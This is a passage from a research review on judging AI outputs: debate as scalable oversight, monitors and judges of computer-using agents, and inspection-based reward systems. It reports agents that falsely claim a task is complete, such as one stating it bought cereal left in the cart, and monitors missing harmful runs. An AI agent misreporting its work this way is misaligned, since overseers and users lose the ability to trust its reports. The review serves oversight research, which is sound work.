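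Raters were therefore safer relying on the source than on the model's account of it, but the model's choice of quotations also mattered. Raters who received only the search results, without selected quotations, scored 68.7 per cent, about the same as with no help. Selected quotations can mislead by omission, as a summary can, although these raters could open the linked pages and search for themselves. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong, which would make them look safer than they are.

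Quotations no longer clearly improved accuracy once raters had gained experience. In a later round on the same 280 sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1 per cent, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent.

The best result came from using the assistant's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotations for the other sentences. This gave 91.3 per cent accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no assistance. Some of this gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also tested the 62 per cent cut-off on the same sentences they used to choose it.

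### Judging an agent from its own account

An AI agent that works for hours leaves a record too long for most people to read. The shortest substitute is the agent's closing message, but it is an unreliable way to detect failure. In *CURA* (2026), an agent carried out tasks on a desktop computer and failed in 71 runs. It ended 64 of those by saying the task was complete, and in none of the 71 did it end by saying it had failed.

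Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what a judge misses when it receives only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi took correct runs by an agent at a simulated customer-support desk and inserted a single fault into each. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so no judge could have found them from the reply. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input was the same for both. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. That perfect score may not carry over to real work, which is messier than a scripted support desk.

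Agents also summarise their own work as they go to save space, then rely on the summary instead of the full history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tested whether two models could find the errors in 300 entries from such summaries. The models judged whether each entry had a source in the record and whether it was correct, and both were better at the first task. When one of them rated an entry as supported, it was right 96.9 per cent of the time, but it recognised only 64.2 per cent of the supported entries. Using it to filter a summary would therefore remove many supported entries along with the unsupported ones.

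### Judging an agent from someone else's summary

A summary written by a separate model can help a judge. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out 52 harmful tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall or leaking private data. One monitor checked the agent's actions step by step and raised an alarm if anything looked malicious. Another used a report on the whole run, compiled from summaries of each step. The summaries improved detection by up to 13 per cent.

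Many harmful tasks consist of steps that look harmless on their own. Copying pictures into a folder could be part of a backup or a theft, and a report on the whole run makes it easier to tell which. In Mohammadi's test, though, the evidence was in a single step, which a summary can leave out.

Tian and colleagues' detection score measures only the share of harmful tasks that the monitor caught, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent. The score also leaves out the resources needed to write the summaries.

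Shortening the record by fixed rules is cheaper than having a model summarize it. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut each record to a set length, marked likely signs of failure and passed the result to a single judge. This cost about a sixth as much as AgentRx, another evaluation system, and took less than an eighth of the time. On one collection of records, it also agreed with human annotators about where the run went wrong roughly 20 to 35 percentage points more often than AgentRx did. Because AgentRx is a different system, the comparison doesn't show how much the judge lost by not having the full record.

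A direct test would give one judge the same runs as both summaries and full records, and would measure false alarms and cost as well as detections. None of these experiments does all of that.

Even a judge with the full record can miss the evidence in it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that receive a fixed packet of material from those that can gather more. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared giving judges long records of computer work all at once with giving them tools to look things up in those records. On the harder tasks, the tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6 to 80.9 per cent but lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, from 77.6 to 70.4. The judges had most trouble identifying unwanted side effects, such as publishing unrequested text. A summary that covers only the requested task would probably omit those side effects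 too.

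## Debates about pictures before a judge who cannot see them

A judge who reads a single caption or summary cannot tell what it leaves out or gets wrong. Debate adds a second model that has seen the same material and gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight and tested it on pictures, with a judge who saw only a few pixels of each.

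### How debate works

Two models receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both models train to win. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, the winning strategy is to give the true answer, because an opponent can expose a false one. Irving and colleagues think experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting.

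A debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge to check. Suppose a debater gives a wrong figure for how many prime numbers there are below a million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to the debater's original figure, at least one of them is wrong, so the opponent picks that half and the debater has to split it again. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, and the judge has only had to check some additions and test that number.

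Irving and colleagues describe this advantage with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks can verify a single model's answer only if it comes with evidence that is quick to check, which corresponds to the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could decide any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that need modest memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The researchers do not expect real models to reach that limit.

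### A digit judged from six pixels

In the experiment, the debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of such images. The judge, a small network, saw only six of the image's pixels, or four in another version. The researchers had trained it to recognise digits from random non-black pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. A search program picked the debaters' moves, so the experiment tested strong play rather than training.

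| How the judge's pixels were chosen | Correct, 4 pixels | Correct, 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without a debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By debaters, with a liar free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By debaters, with a liar who first commits to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

For the last row, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image. Commitment makes a large difference because an uncommitted liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. The lies that succeeded mostly claimed an 8 or a 9, probably because of the rule about non-black pixels. To refute an 8, the honest debater would have needed to show a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

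Random pixels are an easy standard to beat, since anyone who sees the digit can pick more informative ones. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) also compares debate with a harder standard, consultancy, in which one adviser proposes an answer and chooses all the evidence for it. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. When the judge had trained only on random squares, ideal debaters proposed the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than an ideal adviser across all six sets of images. The adviser did badly because it could search for the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge.

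That advantage disappeared when the judge trained on squares chosen the same way as those it would later see. On MNIST, with a judge that also knew the proposed answer, the adviser proposed the right digit 94 per cent of the time and the debaters 88 to 94 per cent, depending on the rules. Every square an adviser reveals is real, so it can mislead only through which squares it chooses, and a judge that has learned how advisers choose can allow for that.

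### Evidence that nobody can fake

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in words before a judge who cannot see it. Each player can reveal one pixel to the judge per debate. Suppose the honest player says that one spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Eventually the dispute narrows to the colour of a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Players often don't need to reveal their pixel, because someone who could disprove a claim about a colour and doesn't has in effect conceded it. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult if the players knew what they were doing.

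The game works because a revealed pixel certainly comes from the photograph. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The same is true of a picture if the judge sees no part of it. If the picture shows a cat, the honest debater describes a cat, but a skilled liar can say exactly what an honest debater would have said about a picture of a dog. Both descriptions are detailed and consistent, so the judge can only go by how common cats and dogs are.

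An opponent can still expose a clumsy liar, such as one who contradicts an earlier statement or gets a well-known fact wrong. Even sound evidence won't persuade a judge who is too attached to a false belief or can't follow the argument.

### A text-only judge for two vision models

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested debate without revealing any pixels to the judge. The debaters were four open vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each. The questions came from MME (yes-or-no questions about pictures), MathVista (math problems with figures) and MMMU (college-level problems with images). Two models debated a question only if they had answered it differently, and each defended its own answer.

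Each debater described the picture, argued for its answer and then replied to its opponent in a second round. The judge, a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, received the question, both descriptions and the arguments. Its instructions were to score every observation for relevance, plausibility and detail, keep only those with top marks on all three, and check them against the description from the debater who made them. In consultancy, the judge questioned one model over two rounds and received only that model's description.

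The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Who answered | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 30.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Judge, with the model as single adviser | 46.5% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| Judge, after the model's debates | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

When advising the judge alone, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge more often than it was right. In debates, a model's share of wins roughly matched its accuracy.

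The judge could use the descriptions to check whether a debater was consistent. In one case, a debater counted the cars in a picture that it had described as containing only clouds and sky, and the judge ruled for its opponent. Consistency was less help in a debate about New Jersey and Georgia on a map of hospital beds, which anyone who could see the map could have settled. Each debater said that New Jersey had the darker colour in one round and that Georgia did in the other.

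### How much the debate itself contributed

Molmo-O had the largest gain, 28.6 points, but it was the weakest model and usually wrong when another model disagreed with it, so a judge could have done well by always siding with its opponent. Qwen2.5-VL provides a stricter test. Always siding with it would have given 55.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 for debate. But consultancy reached 59.9, so the opponent's arguments added very little. Adhikari and Lapata found that accuracy suffered under both protocols when one debater was far better than the other, as in Molmo-O's disputes with Qwen2.5-VL on MME.

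The judge was also more than four times the size of the debaters, and its training included distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Although it could not see the pictures, it may well have reasoned better than the debaters. Some questions also hardly require the picture. One MMMU problem asks how many molecules of saccharin one can make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A judge that knows the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out the answer, four, without seeing the picture.

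The consultancy results also suggest that the judge relied on more than the arguments it heard. Molmo-O was right on 30.7 per cent of its disputed questions, yet a judge that heard only Molmo-O was right on 46.5 per cent. The judge may have used its own knowledge, but it may also have guessed, because nearly half of the disputes were over yes-or-no questions, and guessing gets about half of those right.

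Picking one of the two debaters at random would have been right about 42 per cent of the time, so a judge that was right 59 per cent of the time was clearly getting useful information. That information could have come from the arguments, the descriptions or the wording of the question. Separating these would require giving the same judge the question alone, then the question with the descriptions, and then the full debate. Adhikari and Lapata report no such comparison. They also didn't test a smaller judge or one that saw the image, though they suggest partial access to the image for future work. They acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge.

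### Judges who can read the source

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did test judges with direct access to the evidence, but the evidence was articles, not pictures. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In debates on the reading tasks, debaters could quote from an article that the judge did not have, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not.

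All four judges did best when they read the article themselves and heard no debate. The three stronger judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, but Gemma 7B did no better with debate than with no help. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model should use the information directly if it can.

A verified quotation from an article serves the same purpose as a revealed pixel from a photograph, and it may help the judge more than the argument around it. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The raters who checked Gemini's sentences with the help of quotations showed a similar pattern. The text-only judge in Adhikari and Lapata's study had no verified evidence.

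The ranking of debate and consultancy depends on how often the adviser is right. Kenton and colleagues' advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look bad, so the researchers also looked at only the cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the reading tasks, that answer was right 88 per cent of the time, and judges in these cases were more accurate with an adviser than with a debate. Debate was much better when the chosen answer was wrong. This helps to explain debate's lead in the picture experiment, which included only disputed questions, on which most advisers were wrong more often than right. A test on all the questions might rank the two protocols differently.

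Kenton and colleagues also used MMMU, but both the judge and the debaters saw the images. Debate made no statistically significant difference compared with letting the judge answer directly.

How a judge uses criticism also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that debates about code, logic and mathematics helped in five of eight pairings of debaters and judges, mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. An earlier version of the paper reports that debate worked when judges treated a criticism as something to verify instead of accepting it on authority, but a judge who cannot see the picture can verify very little.

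### The same questions with and without the image

In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared judges that had an image with judges that didn't, though without a debate. They used 79 multiple-choice questions on which their method for correcting the answers of vision-language models had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Two outside models answered these questions with and without the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 93.7 per cent correctly with the image and 48.1 per cent without it. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 81.0 and 44.3 per cent.

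These gaps do not measure how much seeing the image helps a judge in general. The researchers used the correct answers to select the 79 questions, and a more typical set might give a different gap. They also gave the models different settings for thinking and output length depending on whether the image was present. Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the image. The lower figures also do not show how much the models inferred from the text, since models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

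### Training on the reasoning of a judge that cannot see

Adhikari and Lapata then trained vision models on the judge's verdicts. The 32-billion-parameter model rewrote each verdict as an answer with reasons, worded as if the writer could see the picture. They trained the learner to produce this text from the picture and the question, and always tested it on a collection it had not trained on.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model that took no part in the debates. The averages come from the preprint *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025).

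| LLaVA-1.5 | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.5% | 69.1% | 33.7% | 45.3% |
| After training on consultancy verdicts | 33.3% | 59.3% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| After training on debate verdicts | 36.6% | 75.4% | 44.4% | 52.1% |

The published version of the paper weights each collection by its size, which gives averages of 56.0 per cent before training, 50.4 with consultancy and 62.3 with debate. Almost all of the drop with consultancy was on MME, and no other learner's average fell. Three stronger models improved overall with both kinds of verdict, and debate's lead over consultancy was only 0.6 to 2.0 points. More data can't explain that lead, because consultancy supplied about twice as many examples.

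It is less clear how much of the improvement came from debate. A much larger reasoning model wrote the training text, and a small model can benefit from imitating a larger one's reasoning whether or not a debate prompted it. Training another copy of the small model on explanations that the same judge wrote without reading any arguments would help settle this.

The learner, unlike the judge, sees the picture. About four in ten debate verdicts were wrong, and some of the explanations behind them presumably mention things the picture does not show. Training then teaches the learner to state those details even though the picture it sees contradicts them. Adhikari and Lapata measured only whether the final answers were right, so a learner could have improved on their tests while becoming less accurate about what is in the picture.

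## Screenshots as evidence that a computer task was done

After an AI agent operates a computer by clicking, typing and running commands, a judge has to determine whether it did what the user asked. The judge is usually a vision-language model that receives the instruction, some screenshots and a log of the agent's actions. Unlike the text-only judge in the debates, it can process images, but computer tasks often change things that never appear on the screen, such as files, saved settings and an application's stored data.

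### What the screen leaves out

In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must export a LibreOffice Impress presentation to the desktop as an image named `res.png`. The Impress window looks the same whether the agent completes the export or cancels the last dialog, but only the completed export writes a new file to the disk. Like the rater whose installation log mentioned only the drivers, a judge who sees only a screenshot of that window cannot tell whether the task was done. Even a screenshot of the desktop with an icon named `res.png` would not show whether the image is the right one or whether the file was there before the agent started.

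Some judges also receive an accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that screen readers for blind users rely on. It lists each button, field and link with its label, value and state. A judge can use it to read text that is too small in the screenshot, find the address behind a link or check whether a box is ticked. For the export, however, the tree would list the menus and slides in the Impress window, and it would include `res.png` only if a window showing the desktop's files were open.

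A screenshot can also be out of date. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, an agent filled in a spreadsheet column with a command, but the open window did not refresh. A judge that saw only the screenshots reported a failure, although the file contained all the right values.

### Expert labels for web tasks

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models judge web agents. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to office software. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled each run for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. They could consult the website when the screenshots were not enough. When two of them labelled the same runs, they agreed about success 89.3 per cent of the time.

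None of the 12 judges reached 70 per cent precision, which is the share of accepted runs that had actually succeeded. The best, GPT-4o with an accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8 per cent and accepted 83.1 per cent of the true successes. Lù and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with different views of the final page. In every condition it received the agent's actions and stated reasoning as well.

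| View of the final page | Precision | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge. The differences in precision are small, though. Among the larger models, GPT-4o was slightly more precise with the tree and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the screenshot. In the first row, a judge with no view of the final page did almost as well as the others, so it must have relied mainly on the agent's own account.

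That account was sometimes false. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed. Another agent, which had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, stopped after putting the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

### Training on false successes

The simplest way to train on such verdicts is to keep the accepted runs and have the agent imitate them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 300 of 1,000 runs. A judge with GPT-4o's figures would accept about 357 of them, 249 successes and 108 failures. This is a much better training set than all 1,000 runs, but the failures left in it are the ones that look finished, so an agent that imitates them learns to stop with the item still in the cart and report a purchase.

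In reinforcement learning, a false claim that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a real export and is easier to produce. The robot hand example has the same problem. Rejecting real successes usually does less harm because it only wastes good runs. But if a judge rejects every run whose result is hidden in a file, the agent gets no reward from which to learn those tasks.

### Judges of recordings in 2026

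Newer models judge recordings more accurately. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had graduate students label 931 runs across 59 Android apps. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots spread over the run, was right 90.9 per cent of the time. With only the final screenshot, four models scored between 80.5 and 85.5 per cent. When the researchers used judges to train agents, the more accurate judges produced better agents.

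*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7 per cent. On a subset of 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed, it scored 69.7 per cent, the same as a judge that always answered "fail" would have scored.

On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1 per cent of the successes and rejected 88.9 per cent of the failures. About 43 per cent of the runs were successes, so the judge's precision was roughly 86 per cent. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeded in only one run in ten and the judge's two rates stayed the same, more than half of the runs the judge accepted would be failures. Agents often have success rates that low when they start training on hard tasks.

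Every judge's most common error was the harmful one, accepting an incomplete task, which made up two-thirds of all mistakes. Changing which screenshots a judge received moved its accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the log of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered it by 7.2 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, as the 2025 results had suggested.

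These figures may be too favourable for tasks with hidden results. In both of the 2026 benchmarks, the annotators worked from recordings of the runs. If an export failed without a visible sign, the annotators and the judge could both miss the failure, and this would count as agreement. Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the hand-written programs that other benchmarks use to check the machine itself. The best judges came close to 90 per cent agreement on phones and within about 6 points of that on the web, but fell well short on desktop computers. Faults in the programs caused some of that disagreement.

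### Proposing conditions and checking the machine

Hand-written checks can read files and settings, but someone has to write one for every task. Shi and colleagues' Interactive Reward Agent, published in July 2026, has a model work out the checks instead. The model first uses the instruction and the first and last screenshots to list the conditions that must hold if the task is done. For the export, the conditions might be that `res.png` exists on the desktop, is a valid image and shows the presentation.

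The model then tests each condition by running commands, reading files or clicking through the interface. If one route finds nothing, it can try another. A condition counts as met only if the model has found explicit evidence for it, and the reward is

r = number of conditions met / number of conditions.

A run counts as a success if its reward is above 0.8. A run with five or fewer conditions must therefore meet all of them, but a run with six can fail one and still pass.

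The researchers tested the system by replaying 321 recorded runs on an Ubuntu desktop so that judges could inspect the machine afterwards. The task's result was an output file in 192 runs and a hidden setting in 89. A judge could normally decide only the remaining 40 runs from the screen. Each task's hand-written check supplied the correct verdict. The first four judges in the table are earlier methods that look only at screenshots.

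| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 47.0% | 1 of 171 | 0 of 150 |
| ZeroGUI | 67.6% | 95 of 171 | 28 of 150 |
| DigiRL | 78.5% | 110 of 171 | 8 of 150 |
| DistRL | 78.8% | 112 of 171 | 9 of 150 |
| Interactive Reward Agent, Qwen3.6 | 85.0% | 125 of 157 | 16 of 164 |
| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 125 of 164 | 8 of 157 |
| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 118 of 152 | 8 of 169 |

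The fairest comparison uses the same model with and without inspection. GPT-5.5 scored 78.5 per cent from the first and last screenshots and 86.9 per cent when it could inspect the machine. Compared with DigiRL and DistRL, the system with inspection accepted more successes but only slightly fewer failures. Those two judges already accepted few failures, unlike most judges in OSReward. They also missed more than a third of the successes, and inspection provided evidence for some of these.

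Inspection helped most with the media player VLC, the email program Thunderbird and tasks that span several applications, where the evidence is often in a settings file or another program. Shi and colleagues also had people label 100 runs on newly generated tasks. The system's verdicts matched their labels on every run in Chrome, VS Code, the image editor GIMP and the operating system's settings, on 10 of 11 in Thunderbird, and on 30 of 35 in LibreOffice. In all six disagreements, the system rejected a run that people had labeled a success. Because 71 of the 100 runs had failed, a judge that always answered "fail" would have matched the human labels 71 times.

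When Qwen3.6 could click through the machine's interface but did not have the list of conditions or the other tools, it accepted far fewer real successes than when it judged from screenshots alone. It may have treated its own failure to find the evidence as a sign that the agent had failed.

The researchers then trained agents on the system's rewards and tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent trained with hand-written checks succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time. An agent trained on the same tasks with rewards from the Interactive Reward Agent succeeded 34.0 per cent of the time, and one trained with those rewards on generated tasks that had no hand-written checks succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time. The automatic rewards were therefore almost as useful as the hand-written checks. But Shi and colleagues don't report the agent's score before training or the score of an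 agent trained on a screenshot judge's rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much inspection contributed.

### Two systems named VeriCUA

In October 2026, two groups published systems that inspect the computer to check whether a task was done, both named VeriCUA (CUA stands for "computer-using agent"). One is by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Southwest Jiaotong University and Tsinghua University. In their *VeriCUA*, a judge decides what to check and when to stop, and a probe operates the interface to carry out the checks. When a task required notes on every slide, for example, their trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, since one is enough to prove failure. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, had the probe compare all the slides and never reached a verdict.

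Wang and colleagues trained only the judge. The reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one were both larger when the judge had not used the probe. On 414 OSWorld runs, a trained judge with four billion parameters agreed with the official checks 74.1 per cent of the time without the probe and 82.0 per cent with up to two rounds of probing. GPT-5.4, given a few examples but no training, scored 81.4 per cent and used more than twice as many probe tokens. The trained judge's lead was larger on phone tasks, which it had not trained on, at 77.5 per cent against 66.3. On web tasks it was right only 62.8 per cent of the time, which was still the best result.

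Wang and colleagues also trained agents with different rewards and counted how many of 280 tasks each agent solved at least once in four attempts. The agent solved 123 before training, 127 after training with ZeroGUI's screenshot judge, 128 with the untrained version of VeriCUA and 132 with the trained version. This is a better test of inspection than Shi and colleagues' because it includes the agent's score before training and a screenshot judge, but the differences are only a few tasks. They report a probing rate of 4.3 per cent during training, which suggests that most rewards were still based on the recording.

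The other system, described in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google and the University of Hong Kong. Its model explores the machine before listing the requirements, so that it knows where an application keeps its data. The agent's claim to have finished can never satisfy a requirement. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but refuting it takes two separate checks. If the evidence neither confirms nor refutes a requirement, the system abstains.

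The table compares it with a judge that also uses Gemini 3 Flash but receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. Abstentions count as "fail".

| Test | Accuracy, screenshot | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Failures accepted, screenshot | Failures accepted, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
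| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

Here the share of failures accepted as successes fell by at least half, partly because an abstention can never produce a false success. On AndroidWorld, the researchers also tested a version that could inspect only the interface. Access to files and stored data raised the share of runs the system could decide from 45 to 82 per cent, but the number of false successes stayed at three. As with the Interactive Reward Agent, reading the hidden state mainly helped to confirm successes. The strict rules about evidence probably prevented many false successes.

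Accessibility trees had a similar effect on recorded web tasks. The system could settle 33 per cent of the runs from the evidence with screenshots alone, and 75 per cent with screenshots and trees. Overall accuracy was 80.0 per cent in both cases, because the system falls back on a quick first judgment for runs it cannot settle, and that judgment was evidently about as accurate as one based on the evidence. With trees alone, it settled 85 per cent of the runs, but accuracy fell to 76.7 per cent.

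A recording also limits what further exploration can find. On the full OSReward set, this version of VeriCUA scored 87.2 per cent, compared with 87.0 for a single call to the same model. On the hard cases it raised accuracy from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent, but much of that gain came from rejecting more runs in a set where 70 per cent had failed. Balanced accuracy rose only from 65.2 to 68.3 per cent.

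No experiment compares the three inspecting systems with one another, and their tests use different runs. They differ mainly in how they inspect and in what they do when evidence is missing:

| | Interactive Reward Agent | VeriCUA (Tsinghua) | VeriCUA (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of inspection | commands, files and the interface | the interface, through a probe | read-only commands, files and the interface |
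| Choice of checks | prompted model | trained model | prompted model |
| If evidence is missing | condition fails | up to two rounds of probing | abstains |
| Desktop accuracy without and with inspection | 78.5% and 86.9% | 74.1% and 82.0% | 73.4% and 79.5% |

The gains on desktop tasks are similar, at six to eight points, but the baselines differ. Wang and colleagues switched off their trained judge's probe, Shi and colleagues gave the same model the first and last screenshots, and Google's screenshot judge received only the last screenshot and answered in a single word.

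### The cost of looking

In OSReward's example, a modest training run of 200 updates, each using 16 tasks with 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. Having Claude Opus 4.8 read the recordings and give these verdicts would cost about $4,000. OSReward also trained its own nine-billion-parameter judge, which would give the same number of verdicts for about $68. This judge was 86.1 per cent accurate on the full set and 60.2 per cent on the hard cases.

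Inspection takes more computation than judging screenshots. With GPT-5.5, the Interactive Reward Agent used a median of 14,900 tokens per run, about five times as many as the screenshot judge. The mean was 59,500, almost twenty times as many, because a few runs required very long searches. Google's VeriCUA took about 97 seconds per run on AndroidWorld. Inspection also requires access to the machine in the state the agent left it, so it isn't possible for most old recordings.

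### Checks that change the machine

An inspecting judge can change the result it is checking. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, the task was to mirror a picture in GIMP. The agent flipped the picture but left the save dialog open, and the judge tried to dismiss the dialog to see the canvas. A judge that clicked "Save" at that point would complete the task itself.

Shi and colleagues ran the hand-written check after each inspection, so the judge's own actions could change the correct verdict. The check counted 171 runs as successful for the screenshot judges and 152 to 164 for the inspecting versions. The researchers attribute these differences to the inspections and to replays that did not match exactly. With GPT-5.5, there were 19 fewer successes, or about 6 per cent of the runs, which is not negligible compared with a gain of 8.4 points.

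Wang and colleagues recorded the official result before the probe acted and told the probe not to repair the agent's work. They also ran each test on its own replayed machine and used only runs whose outcome was the same in six replays. Sun and colleagues at Google enforced the restriction with software that accepts only commands from a fixed read-only list and compares the relevant data before and after each check. On AndroidWorld, it also works from a saved copy of the phone's state, which takes about 15 seconds to restore. The researchers also record the app data before the agent starts. In the export example, such a record would show whether `res.png` was an old file.

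### Errors that remain when the evidence is available

Many of the Interactive Reward Agent's remaining errors come from choosing the wrong conditions to check. In the GIMP case, it found "Undo Flip Layer" in the program's menus and accepted the run because the instruction did not mention saving, but the hand-written check required a saved file. In another case, the user wanted VLC to fill the whole screen. The judge saw playback controls in the screenshot and answered "fail" without checking the window's size, which would have shown that VLC did fill the screen.

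In other cases, a person who read the instructions might agree with the judge. One user asked Chrome to warn them about unsafe websites. The judge accepted the "Standard" level of protection, but the official check required "Enhanced", a word the user never used. Another user asked for the Solarized Dark theme in the terminal. The judge rejected the run because it found a different dark palette, but the official check accepted any dark theme. Shi and colleagues count both of the judge's answers as errors.

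Writing checks by hand involves the same difficulty of deciding what an instruction requires. In AgentRewardBench, hand-written checks had a precision of 83.8 per cent, higher than any model judge, but they passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful. One check required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

The verdict from Google's VeriCUA differed from the official result in 81 of 814 recorded runs. A model from another family reviewed these cases without being shown either verdict. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 51 cases and the official result in 20, and was inconclusive in 10. The reviewer had only the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, so it could not settle a dispute about a hidden file. In the live OSWorld test, Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false successes were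 real successes that the official check had marked as failures.

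## Rendered images as the test of generated code

When the task is to write code for a chart, a table, a drawing or a web page, the picture is most of what the user wanted, whereas a screenshot of a desktop can miss the file that an agent was asked to create. The learner writes the code, software renders it as an image, and the judge scores the image. Seeing the image can help the judge because two very different programs may draw the same chart, and a single wrong character can move a bar or swap two columns.

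### From one score to thousands of tokens

The judge scores the whole picture, but training has to adjust the probability of each token of code. If a drawing were made only of continuous numbers, such as the position of a circle, software could calculate how a small change in each number would alter the picture. But a language model picks tokens one at a time, and nothing lies halfway between the token for a circle and the token for a rectangle.

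Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, therefore had the model make many attempts and compared them. Their models write SVG, a text format that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. For each target image, the model writes 64 programs, and the reward R measures how closely each rendered drawing matches the target. Program i's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

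Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₆₄) / 64.

Training makes every token in a program more likely if the program's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the rewards in a group of four programs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Every token in the first program gets +0.2, including any that drew a line in the wrong place, and every token in the last gets −0.2, including any that drew a perfect circle. These errors tend to cancel over many groups because good choices turn up more often in programs that score well.

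This worked for a model that could already write SVG. Rodriguez and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million pairs of images and code, then used about 16,000 more images to cut its pixel error on difficult drawings from 8.60 to 4.01. When they skipped the training on pairs, the error was still 14.23, because a model that rarely produces a sensible drawing has few good attempts to learn from.

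### Near-perfect scores for wrong pictures

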